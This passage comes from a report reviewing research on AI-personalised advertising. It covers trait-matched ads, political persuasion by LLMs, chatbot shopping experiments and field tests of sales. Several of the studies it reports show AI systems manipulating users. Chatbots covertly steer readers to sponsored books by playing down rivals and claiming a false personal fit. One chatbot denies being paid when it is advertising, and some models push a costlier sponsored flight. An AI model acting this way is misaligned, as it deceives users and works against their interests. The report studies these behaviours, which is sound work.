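In 2024 Matz ran further experiments, using messages written by ChatGPT. The prompts were very short, such as a request for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". Of 33 tests, 20 showed a clear benefit from matching. Matching to extraversion and openness usually helped, while matching to agreeableness did not. Meguellati and colleagues describe these experiments as showing that tailored messages outperform untailored ones, which overstates how consistent the results were.

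Most of those tests compared messages written for different kinds of people. The last experiment also compared a tailored advertisement with a generic one, which is the comparison a company would want. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for 297 people whose personalities the researchers already knew. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more for the trip, on average, than people who first saw a generic one. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both advertisements, the difference shrank to $58. For Nike trainers there was no clear difference either way.

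A weekend in Rome may be easier to tailor than a pair of trainers, because the trip can be a quiet walk through old streets or a night out until four, while the trainers are the same for every buyer. A tailored advertisement can therefore describe a trip that would suit the person. If this explanation is right, a good part of the benefit from matching comes from telling people something relevant. This is closer to the workshop that tells waiters about comfort than to the manipulation that critics fear.

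These experiments used GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than current models. Kellogg Insight reported in May 2026 that studies in this area generally find individualised messages more effective than generic ones, although the studies differ a great deal in design. Most match a message to a single trait. Teeny thinks AI could combine several traits and learn, for instance, that a particular science-fiction fan can't stand dragons. He also warns that people may find too much personalisation creepy.

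### AI advertisements against human ones

AI can write advertisements that people like at least as much as human-written ones. Meguellati and colleagues tested this in two surveys, with and without personality matching.

The survey on personality asked 400 Americans about an imaginary phone called the Xphone. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line advertisements for people high in openness and for people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions. The human-written advertisements came from earlier research. When participants picked a favourite from all four, 51.1% chose one by AI and 48.9% chose one by a person, effectively a tie. The most popular line was a human-written one for people high in openness, with 31.8% of the choices.

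Each participant also rated one advertisement on a five-point scale. Open people gave the AI advertisement written for them an average of 4.14 for intention to buy, while everyone else gave it 3.69. The difference may be a matching effect, or open people may just like new phones more. A better test would compare how open people responded to the advertisement written for them and to an equally good general one.

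In the other survey, 800 people chose between two complete advertisements for the phone, one by a person and one by AI. Neither was tailored to the viewer's personality, and both used the same general principle of persuasion, such as expert authority or the product's popularity. This time 59.1% preferred the AI version and 40.9% the human one.

| Principle | Share who preferred the AI advertisement |
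|---|---|
| Authority (experts recommend it) | 63.0% |
| Consensus (other people like it) | 62.5% |
| Cognition (it has logical advantages) | 59.5% |
| Scarcity (it may soon run out) | 51.5% |

Participants often said the AI advertisements sounded professional and had pictures that suited the words. The result for scarcity was a tie, possibly because people have learned to distrust "act now" messages, whoever writes them.

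The two surveys can't show whether general principles persuade better than personality matching. AI tied with people when it wrote for personalities and won when it used general principles, but the second survey also used much newer models, including GPT-5, and added AI-generated pictures. Its human advertisements followed the same general principles as the AI ones, so the 59.1% measures how well AI carried out a principle, not whether the principle works better than tailoring. Meguellati and colleagues say that the two sets of results don't allow a direct statistical comparison.

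They also report that AI kept its lead over human work even among people who recognised it as AI. About half of those who correctly identified the AI advertisement had chosen it, compared with 71.5% of those who guessed wrong. But participants chose before anyone asked them about AI. Some may have picked the advertisement they liked and then assumed a human had made it, in which case the gap is not a penalty for being AI.

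The survey is good evidence that companies can replace some human copy with AI copy without annoying people, but it doesn't show whether they would sell more. A person can prefer one advertisement for an imaginary phone, and find it more professional than the alternative, without intending to buy any phone this year.

### Political arguments as a second test

Studies of political persuasion are a useful check on this evidence because researchers can assign messages at random and then measure people's opinions, without having to wait for the one person in 10,000 who buys something.

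Some political experiments still rely on people's ratings of the message. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 2,851 British participants in four groups rated how persuasive they found ten political advertisements. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports that people find political advertisements more persuasive when the advertisements match their level of openness. The British researchers defend their measure by citing a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, but a correlation of that size means the ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in those attitudes or intentions.

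A political experiment described by MIT Sloan used a better design. The researchers first tested a set of messages to learn which worked best, overall and for different kinds of voter. They then gave new participants the best overall message, a random message, or one that a machine-learning model had picked for them. The targeted messages did best, so matching can beat a strong general message. But picking messages based on several personal characteristics worked no better than using one. If that also holds for shopping, a mattress company that knows Ana has a bad back might gain very little from the other thousand entries in her profile.

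Experiments with chatbots seem to contradict each other. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without it, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people.

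Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts had found nothing comparable a year earlier, in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). GPT-4 wrote a political message for each of several thousand participants, and for some of them it used what they had disclosed about themselves. Messages written without personal data moved opinion by 6.2 percentage points and personalised ones by 4.8. The difference could be due to chance, but the study gave no evidence that personalisation helped.

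In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and a larger team had about 77,000 people in Britain talk with 19 models about more than 700 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade, or instructing it to pack its answers with information, made it substantially more persuasive. Personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average.

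The results conflict partly because the studies make different comparisons. Salvi's headline figure compares a personalised AI with a human. Hackenburg's experiments compare an AI that has personal data with one that doesn't, which isolates the data's effect. GPT-4 could be much more persuasive than people even if little of that advantage came from knowing its audience's age and politics.

Salvi's experiment was also small, with 900 people spread over several conditions, so its estimate was imprecise. GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%, but the data were consistent with an increase of anywhere from about 26% to 161%. Small experiments are more likely to exaggerate an effect when they find one. Conversation is now a much weaker explanation for the difference between Salvi's result and that of Hackenburg and Margetts, who tested only single messages. A chatbot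 in a debate can keep using what it knows about a person, but later experiments also used conversations and still found little effect from personalisation.

The strength of the general message probably matters most. If a model's general message already contains six good arguments, personal data can help only by improving on them, and most people may find the same arguments convincing. A weak general message leaves more room for improvement. This would also explain why matching on Facebook looked very effective when compared with mismatched advertisements, but much less so when compared with the better advertisement of the pair.

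Personal data may still be more useful in advertising than in politics. A campaigner wants everyone to reach the same conclusion, whereas a shop can offer a shopper a firmer, narrower or cheaper mattress. A chatbot that steers shoppers can change which product it recommends as well as how it argues for it. The political results are therefore a reason for caution about tailored wording, but they are a poor guide to how well tailored recommendations work.

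### Matching a message to a mood

Few studies have directly tested tailoring a message to how a person feels at the moment. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on emotional advertising, given that both its sellers and its critics make such strong claims about its effects.

A 2004 laboratory experiment suggests that matching a message to a person's mood could make it more persuasive. In *Discrete Emotions and Persuasion*, David DeSteno and colleagues made participants sad or angry and then gave them arguments for a political proposal. The arguments worked better when their emotional tone matched the participant's mood. The researchers proposed that sad people expect more sad things to happen, so they find warnings about sad events more believable.

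DeSteno's team knew what people were feeling because it had just made them feel it. An advertiser has to guess, and a wrong guess costs more in tailoring than in targeting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message which fits Ana's mood makes her 10% more likely to buy than a general one does, and a message for the wrong mood makes her 10% less likely. If the software is right 60% of the time, the average gain is

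$$0.6 \times 10\% - 0.4 \times 10\% = 2\%.$$

At 50% accuracy the gain disappears, and below that the company would do better with the general advertisement. Moods also change, so someone who was miserable at midnight may be cheerful when they see the advertisement at breakfast.

The closest evidence on advertising to people while they are anxious comes from experiments on neuroticism, although a lasting tendency to worry differs from a temporary state of worry. These experiments give little support to the idea that anxious people are easy to persuade. In the survey by Meguellati and colleagues, people high in neuroticism rated their intention to buy at 3.77 after seeing the AI advertisement aimed at them, compared with 4.15 for everyone else who saw it. The difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what an advertiser would want, and the human advertisement did no better.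 The researchers suspect that echoing people's anxieties puts them off unless the message also offers safety. Shumanov and colleagues similarly concluded that advertisements to neurotic bank customers should make the purchase seem less risky and offer signs of social acceptance.

Reassurance can do harm, even though it may be kinder than fear. Telling an anxious borrower "You can cancel at any time" helps him if it is true and the terms are fair, but if the loan is a bad one, calming him works against his interests.

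Of the three Facebook campaigns, the puzzle advertisement that began "Phew! Hard day?" is the closest to an appeal to mood. But Facebook showed it to people because they liked certain games, not because of their mood. To test whether matching an advertisement to someone's mood makes it more persuasive, researchers would need to infer people's moods and then randomly show each person a good general advertisement, one that fits the inferred mood, or one that fits a different mood. They would also have to stop the platform from choosing who sees which advertisement.

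Such an experiment would need a very large number of people if it counted purchases. Suppose the general advertisement led to 1.36 purchases per 10,000 people, the rate the introverts' advertisement would have achieved across both of the British beauty retailer's audiences. By the standard Lewis and Rao used for advertising experiments, detecting a 10% improvement would take about 13 million people in each group. A large platform could recruit that many, but a university psychologist would have to ask people which advertisement they liked instead.

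## What changes when a chatbot does the selling

The experiments on matched messages mostly changed the wording of a single advertisement. When Ana asks a chatbot which mattress to buy, its output determines which questions she answers, which mattresses she hears about and how each one is described. A company that buys a banner controls only that banner, which Ana can see is an advertisement. A chatbot working for the company can also describe competitors' mattresses, in the same helpful tone it uses for everything else.

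Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) give an invented example in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. A shopper asks for a leather bag. The assistant suggests a slightly more expensive fabric one, asks whether the shopper carries a laptop, and recommends a matching sleeve. When the shopper hesitates, it offers a discount on the pair. An ordinary shopping site could have listed the sleeve under "frequently bought together" but could not have responded to the hesitation.

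A chatbot can steer a shopper even with a question that seems innocent. Suppose two mattresses last equally long, but one supports the back better and the other stays cooler. If the maker of the cooler one is paying, the chatbot might ask, "Which matters more to you, staying cool or durability?" Ana cares most about her back, but the chatbot doesn't ask about that. She truthfully answers that she wants to stay cool, and it recommends the cooler mattress.

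Li (2026) simulated this trick in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, using pairs of products and software in place of shoppers. The program that made the final recommendation had no information about which product was sponsored. With neutral questions, it picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases. This rose to 70% when Li told the questioning model to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out the rival's. A milder instruction, which mentioned the platform's commercial interest but told the model to stay helpful, changed nothing. An AI judge read 20 of the one-sided conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. It flagged the problem only when it rated whether the question had covered the important differences between the products.

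The simulation used no real shoppers, so it shows that the trick is possible but not how common it is. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) argues that this kind of influence is harder to resist than product placement because "users cannot discount what they cannot perceive".

### An experiment with 2,012 readers

The best evidence that chatbots can steer real people comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Francesco Salvi also led the earlier experiment in which GPT-4 debated people.

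The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 books priced between about $3 and $10. Software picked a fifth of the books at random to treat as sponsored, so on average these were no better than the others and no better suited to the reader.

Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

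- a search engine that moved sponsored books to the top of each page, without labels
- a chatbot that showed the sponsored book first in each set of five but described every book neutrally
- a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books
- a persuasive chatbot with a "Sponsored" label on those books and a warning beforehand that it would promote some of them
- a persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide what it was doing

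Each chatbot ran on one of five models, assigned at random: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or one of two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. There were no clear differences between them.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
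| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Chat with persuasion and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Moving from search to a neutral chatbot changed how often people picked one by only 4.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points.

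The label's effect is less certain than it looks in the table. The share choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8. The researchers also tested the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, on separately recruited groups, so random assignment does not fully rule out other explanations for the difference. The label could still be useful, but even a 15.2-point reduction would leave 46% of people choosing a sponsored book, about twice the share in search.

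Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, although it still did far better than search. A company that steers shoppers secretly may therefore make fewer sales than one that pushes openly.

### Who noticed

After the task, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

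Some people suspect bias whatever they see. About one in nine search users reported it, but the books they named were sponsored only 24% of the time, little better than guessing. People who reported bias in the persuasive chatbot were right 80% of the time, but most of its other users hadn't noticed anything.

Six in ten people in the labelled version also reported no bias, despite the warning and labels. They may have seen the labels and still thought the advice was fair. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed which books had sponsors but didn't connect this to the way the chatbot argued.

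In the earlier experiment by Werner and colleagues, 61% of people noticed that a GPT-4 shopping assistant was trying to influence them. The assistant recommended one of only two products, so its favouritism was probably easier to spot. Even so, about 36% of participants would have changed their choice if it had favoured the other product, and it swayed people who noticed as well as those who didn't. The purchase was imaginary, so this is weaker evidence than the book experiment, but it suggests that noticing a sales pitch only partly protects people from it.

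### How the models steered people

Salvi and colleagues used three AI models to label the sales techniques in 1,207 persuasive conversations, and counted a technique only when all three agreed. In the openly persuasive version, the chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about another book. They used superlatives or emotional language for sponsored books 96 percentage points more often, and claimed a special fit with the reader's tastes 65 points more often. They added caveats or warnings to the other books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. The chatbots rarely gave clearly false praise.

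Playing down rival books predicted success better than praising sponsored ones did. With the other techniques held equal, a conversation in which the chatbot added caveats to every rival and to no sponsored book was about 21 percentage points more likely to end with a sponsored choice than one in which it treated them alike. The corresponding figure was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 points for personalisation. Praise had no clear association with success, but it may still work, because the chatbots praised sponsored books in almost every conversation and left hardly any without praise for comparison.

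These figures don't prove that the techniques caused the choices. The researchers randomly assigned the instruction to persuade, but the models picked their own techniques during the conversation. Suppose a reader loves slow historical novels, and the sponsored book is one while the other four are thrillers. The chatbot can easily claim a good fit and add caveats about the thrillers, but the reader would probably have chosen the historical novel anyway. To separate the technique's effect from that of the reader's taste, researchers would have to instruct some chatbots, chosen at random, to add caveats and the others not to.

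Sponsored books suited readers no better on average, but the chatbots claimed a personal fit for them far more often. A reader would have trouble telling these claims from an honest recommendation. The experiment didn't include a persuasive chatbot that ignored readers' tastes, so we don't know how much of the 61.2% depended on personalisation.

### Did people want the books?

Participants could then keep the book they had chosen or take $1 instead. The researchers had offered $2 in a pilot, but almost everyone took the money.

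| Version of the shop | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning about the sponsors |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 33.1% | 31.8% |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Chat with persuasion and labels | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

Persuasion changed which book people chose, but did not clearly change the share who kept their book instead of taking the dollar. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models really convinced people, since those pushed into choosing a book they didn't want should have been more likely to take the dollar.

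That reading is reasonable, but the test is crude. Roughly two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen, so most had little at stake. The test also compares the book with a dollar rather than with the book the person would have chosen without the sales pitch. Suppose a reader would have picked a novel worth $3 to her but instead picks a sponsored one worth $1.50. She would refuse the dollar for either book, so the test would not detect the $1.50 that the steering cost her.

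A sponsor could be very pleased with the same result. If people kept sponsored books as often as other books, about 23% of the persuasion group kept a sponsored book, compared with 7% of the search group. People did not clearly keep more books overall, so most of that gain probably came from rival books. This resembles the contest between two mattress companies that each pay the platform to take customers from the other.

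The researchers then explained the experiment, named the sponsored books and let people choose again. The share choosing a sponsored book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasive versions. In the openly persuasive one, 26 of 404 people switched away from a sponsored book and five switched to one. The fall was just as large among people who had seen labels throughout. The share also fell by about three points with the neutral chatbot, so some of the reaction may have been to favouritism in a chatbot rather than to the sales pitch.

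Most people who had kept their book still kept it after the explanation. They may have liked the book, or a dollar may have been too little to make them reconsider.

### Beyond a free e-book

Ana would probably be harder to steer when spending $800 on a mattress than the participants were when choosing books. She could read reviews or ask a friend, whereas Salvi and colleagues told participants not to look up the books online. The participants also spent none of their own money. But a real advertiser would try to match the product to the customer, which could make persuasion more effective than it was for books picked at random.

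The experiment covered a single session. Over several months, a chatbot that gave Ana good advice about recipes and tax could earn her trust, which a mattress company would pay to use. But if she bought a bad mattress on its recommendation, she might stop trusting its advice.

The persuasive chatbots were explicitly told to sell, but milder encouragement may be enough. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test of 23 leading models. When the operator gently encouraged them to recommend a sponsored flight, most did, even though it cost about twice as much. Li's mild instruction had no effect, perhaps because it could influence only the question and not the recommendation.

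*Just Ask for a Table* also tested whether users can defend themselves by adding a short request, such as one for a comparison table. The most effective request cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models. This is promising for shoppers who already suspect bias, but most people who chatted with the persuasive bookseller noticed none.

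### Advertisements inside the answers

Salvi's participants had come to choose a product, but Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, put advertisements into a chatbot that people were using for other things, such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. The 179 participants used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o and saw either no advertisements, unlabelled ones, or ones with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer. The software inferred each person's age, interests and personality from the chat, then chose a product related to the topic and worked it into the reply.

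About half of the people shown labelled advertisements didn't notice the label, and almost nobody clicked on it. Among people using GPT-4o, those who saw unlabelled advertisements rated the answers as more credible and helpful than those who saw no advertisements, partly because some mistook the product links for sources. These groups had only about 30 people each, so the difference in ratings may not be reliable. People who saw labelled advertisements trusted the chatbot less, and many called the practice manipulative once they learned about it.

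Some advertisements also spoiled the chatbot's work. One participant asked for help with a teacher's cover letter, and the chatbot added a sentence about making classroom materials with Canva, the design tool. If the teacher hadn't spotted it, an employer would have received the advertisement. Another participant asked the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

Tang and colleagues used models that are now old. Their chatbot advertised in every answer where the product was remotely relevant, about eight times per conversation. A company that wanted to keep its users would probably advertise less, which would also make the advertisements harder to spot. All the advertisements were personalised, so the study can't show what personalisation added. It also measured opinions rather than purchases.

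### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a political policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, and by 13.1 points with a label saying the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label told them little. A more specific warning may work better.

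A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much.

Labels may have failed in the book experiment because they gave people less information than this notice did. A "Sponsored" label identifies the product that somebody paid for. People who read the instructions "argue for this and don't admit it" also learn how to interpret everything the chatbot says. The subject may also matter, since people could be more ready to resist a political campaign than a recommendation for a novel. Somebody would need to repeat the test with a shopping chatbot to find out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that people may start ignoring such notices after seeing them often.

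### Evidence from real conversations

Outside experiments, people can ignore a chatbot's advice. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked volunteers' chatbot conversations to their later browsing. It covered unpaid recommendations of brands that the person had not recently searched for or visited. In the week after a recommendation, 7.2% searched for the brand on Google, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks. The share who visited the brand's pages at online shops rose from 0.8% to 1.8%.

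Interest barely changed in similar brands that the same answer left out, which suggests that the recommendation mattered. But someone already leaning towards a brand may ask questions that lead the chatbot to name it. The researchers, who work for the company that runs the panel, could not see purchases. An extra visit from one person in a hundred is also much smaller than the 39-point difference between persuasion and search in the book experiment, where everyone had to choose something before leaving.

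Transcripts alone provide even less evidence about sales. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) examined 317 records from 2023 to 2025 and found 67 separate conversations in which someone wanted help buying something, mostly hotel stays and other travel. The assistant offered options, places to buy or a conditional preference in 52 of them. Only 18 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase. No user reported buying something, committing to buy it or abandoning the idea, though one rejected the suggested hotels because of their cost and distance.

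People may have booked a room after closing the chat, so these zeros don't mean that nobody bought anything. A careful reader of the transcripts can see what an assistant recommended, and may notice that it praised one hotel and rushed through the others, but can't tell what the user did next or would have done without the advice. The sample was also small and came from a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers. An AI model labelled the conversations without independent human checks.

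Tannenbaum also explains why surveys can give a misleading impression of how often chatbots lead to sales. In one American survey, about 57.5% of AI users said they had at some point bought something because of a chatbot's recommendation. If each conversation about a purchase has the same independent chance $q$ of producing a sale, the chance of at least one sale in $m$ conversations is

$$1-(1-q)^m.$$

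If a chatbot had a 5% chance of succeeding in each conversation, it would succeed at least once with about 58% of people over 17 conversations. The survey figure is therefore compatible with a low success rate per conversation. In the same survey, 57.5% said they had decided against a purchase because of something a chatbot told them.

### Labelled advertisements beside an answer

The figure of 61.2% comes from chatbots that Salvi and colleagues instructed to favour sponsored books, and it does not apply to the advertisements now in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Researchers who collected early ChatGPT advertisements found them "clearly separated" from the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*.

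The neutral chatbot that listed a sponsored book first is a closer comparison, and only 26.8% of its users chose a sponsored book. But that chatbot hid the sponsorship and put the book among its own recommendations. None of the five versions placed a labelled advertisement underneath a neutral answer.

People may tolerate separate advertisements fairly well. In four experiments, *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that free users preferred a version with advertisements and full features, and that the format of the advertisements (text, images or video) made no significant difference to their use of the service.

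It is harder to convince users that the answers themselves are independent. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* notes that many OpenAI users speculate that ChatGPT's replies contain paid placements. A user who sees a brand in an answer can't tell whether the model learned about it in training or somebody paid for the mention. Several of Tang's participants made the opposite mistake and assumed that paid mentions of Coursera and LinkedIn appeared because the companies were popular.

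The business-sponsored agents that OpenAI began testing in September fall between a labelled ad box and a chatbot that sells secretly. If Ana opens a chat with a mattress company's agent, she should expect it to favour that company's mattresses, as she would in its shop. The nearest experimental comparison is the labelled bookselling chatbot, where 55.5% of users chose a sponsored book. But that chatbot guided them through the whole catalogue, so they may have trusted it more than they would an agent that openly works for one brand.

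## Whether better advertisements produce more profit

The books in the chatbot experiment were free, so a bookseller can't tell from it whether a persuasive chatbot would pay for itself. To profit from an advertisement, a company needs people to notice it, click on it and buy something they would not have bought anyway, at a price that covers both the product and the advertising. Before the cost of advertising, the average profit per person reached is

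$$c \times b \times i \times m,$$

where $c$ is the chance of a click, $b$ the chance that a click leads to a purchase, $i$ the share of those purchases that are incremental and $m$ the profit on one sale. The $\Delta p$ in the break-even rule is the change in $c \times b \times i$.

Few people click on advertisements. Ju and Aral's *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes a field test on the social network X in which 4,932,373 showings produced 7,546 clicks, or about one click for every 650 showings.

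The gain from extra clicks can disappear at any later step. Suppose a mattress company replaces the headline "Mattresses from $800" with "Better sleep for $9 a week", and clicks rise by 10%. If the extra visitors leave when they see the full price, $b$ falls and the company sells no more mattresses than before. If it pays by the click, its profit falls because its advertising bill rises by 10%. The new headline might instead attract people who had already decided to buy, which lowers $i$, or lead to more returns, which lowers $m$.

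Counting clicks can also hide a success, as in the British beauty campaign, where matched advertisements brought more purchases but no more clicks.

### Tests that counted clicks

Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta staff, tested the company's text-writing tool for ten weeks in early 2024 with 34,849 American advertisers. They compared it with an older AI tool, not with human copywriters. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with the newer tool (about 3.3%, up from 3.1%), though the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%.

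Advertisers who had the new tool also created 18.5% more versions of their text. Meta's system favours the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may come from giving the system more to choose from rather than from better writing.

In 2023, Taboola, which places advertisements on sites such as NBC News and USA Today, released a free tool for generating pictures with AI. *AI in disguise* (2025), by university researchers Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, used Taboola's records to compare AI pictures with human ones. The study included only "sibling" advertisements, which the same advertiser had created on the same day for the same campaign. It covered 1,186 groups of siblings from 202 advertisers.

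People clicked on ads with AI-made pictures 0.76% of the times they were shown, and on ads with human-made pictures 0.65% of the time, so the click rate was about 17% higher for AI. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared each AI picture only with human-made pictures from the same campaign. Some campaigns attract more clicks whatever picture they use, and AI pictures seem to have made up a larger share of the showings in those campaigns. Within the same campaign, the data are compatible with AI pictures having a click rate anywhere from 19% lower to 6% higher.

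For campaigns aimed at purchases, Exner and colleagues also checked how often a click led to one. They found no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a small loss or a large gain. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* reports that a later version of the study again found similar click-through rates and stable conversion rates.

A company can profit from a new advertisement that performs no better than the old one. If it replaces an expensive photo shoot with a free picture, the added cost $C$ in the break-even rule becomes negative, so the company gains even when $\Delta p$ is zero. Taboola uses this argument in its marketing and suggests that advertisers spend some of the savings on reaching more people, a service Taboola sells. The savings come from cheaper production, not from fitting the advertisement to Ana.

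Another study, by researchers at New York University and Emory University, was more favourable to AI. It compared human advertisements with AI-edited versions and with entirely new ones made by AI, according to NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox*. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that, on Google's display network, the entirely new ones got a click-through rate 19% higher than the human ones, while AI edits of human work did not help. Exner and colleagues warn that a test of a few advertisements can favour either side, depending on which ones the researchers pick. That may explain why the two studies disagree.

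Better advertisements can also make each click cheaper. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, had 1,258 people make advertisements for a think tank with the help of AI agents, then ran 1,152 of these on X. Advertisements whose pictures scored one standard deviation higher with human raters cost 30 cents (3.9%) less per click. Those whose text scored one standard deviation higher had a 7.0% higher click-through rate.

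The "personality pairing" in that title is between the person making the advertisement and the AI assistant, so the study doesn't show whether an advertisement should match its readers' personalities. The least successful pairing lowered overall quality ratings by about 0.39 standard deviations, so choosing a better assistant would probably save less than 30 cents a click. The advertisements promoted a report, and the researchers did not measure sales.

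### Seven experiments at an online shop

Evidence on actual spending comes from seven randomised experiments with generative AI that a large cross-border online marketplace ran between September 2023 and June 2024. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses these experiments. One of the five researchers worked for the company during the project, and two were its consultants.

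Five of the experiments measured sales:

| What AI did | What customers had otherwise | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions before a purchase | A message saying nobody was available | +16.3% |
| Interpreted searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation | +2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Human descriptions, often short or missing | +2.1% |
| Wrote phone notifications | Standard messages by staff | +1.6% (could be chance) |
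| Wrote titles for Google advertisements | The sellers' own titles | −4.5% (could be chance) |

In the other two, AI translated live support chats and helped sellers contest customers' attempts to reverse payments through their banks. The company reported improvements in both but gave no sales data.

The chatbot increased average spending by 16.3% compared with no help at all, from about $1.69 to $1.96 per person over two months. In a further comparison, customers who dealt with the chatbot spent 3.7% more than those who dealt with human agents, a difference that could easily be chance. Customers spent 11.5% more when the chatbot passed difficult questions to a person than when they dealt only with people, though that result is also uncertain. The chatbot was therefore valuable mostly because it answered questions that the company had been ignoring.

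AI descriptions helped for a similar reason. In the English-language test, sales rose by 6.5% for products that had fewer than 50 words of description, but did not clearly change for products that already had more.

The phone notifications are the closest of the seven to tailored advertising. Staff had written about 2,000 messages, while the AI wrote nearly 2.7 million, roughly one for each person who received an AI message. Clicks rose by 3.1% and the number of people who bought something rose by 3.0%, and neither increase appears to be due to chance. But even with 13.7 million people taking part, the results were compatible with anything from a fall of about 5% in total spending to a rise of about 8%. Only about one person in 600 bought anything that day, so a few large orders can change the total substantially.

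The test may understate the effect of AI messages, because only 40% of the people in the AI group received one. Fang and colleagues calculate that the effect on those people could be about 4%. But the messages may have worked because they were new to people rather than because they were personalised. The company could test this by sending each person a message that the AI had written for somebody else.

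The Google titles show that AI can also make an advertisement worse. The software sometimes dropped popular phrases such as "New Arrival", and products with AI titles got fewer views and clicks. Fang and colleagues suspect that Google's auction gave those advertisements a lower quality score. The model that wrote the titles had no special training for advertising, whereas Meta had trained its tool on the results of past advertisements.

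Where sales rose, more people bought something, but the average buyer did not clearly spend more. Return rates and customer ratings did not get worse, and returns fell by 3.9% with the AI descriptions and by 11.4% with the notifications. This is good evidence against the worry that AI simply led people to buy things they regretted, though some people keep a disappointing product because returning it is too much trouble.

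The gains were largest among people who had bought little from the site in the previous month, and small or absent among regular customers. eBay's search advertising showed the same pattern. Infrequent buyers may need more help finding things or may be easier to persuade, and the sales data fit both explanations.

### What the $5 consists of

Fang and colleagues scaled up four of the results to a full year and added them together. They estimate that AI brought in between $4.63 and $5.18 of extra sales per consumer:

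| Use of AI | Extra sales per consumer a year |
|---|---|
| Search | $2.63 |
| Chatbot | $1.31 to $1.64 |
| Product descriptions | $0.54 |
| Notifications | $0.15 to $0.37 |

Tailored messages therefore contribute between 3% and 7% of the total, though the effect behind that estimate may be zero. More than half of the total comes from helping people find what they searched for.

The total is probably too high. The researchers left out the Google titles, which they regard as easy to improve. They also assumed that the effects last all year without overlapping and that a typical customer asks the chatbot something every two months. The search figure comes from three languages that the site had served badly, so searches in English may have less room for improvement.

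The $5 is also revenue rather than profit. If the company keeps 25 cents of each dollar, it makes about $1.25 per consumer before paying for the AI. Fang and colleagues did not have the AI's costs, so they could not calculate a return on investment. The company's managers evidently find AI worthwhile, since by 2025 they had put it to more than 60 uses and the company's software was calling AI models more than a billion times a day.

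### Finding the buyer or changing the message

Personal data can help an advertiser reach the right person or say the right thing, but there is much better evidence that it helps them reach the right person. Shops' pixels record purchases as well as visits, and Meta uses this data to learn what kinds of people buy. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the data is worth in more than 70,000 live campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time.

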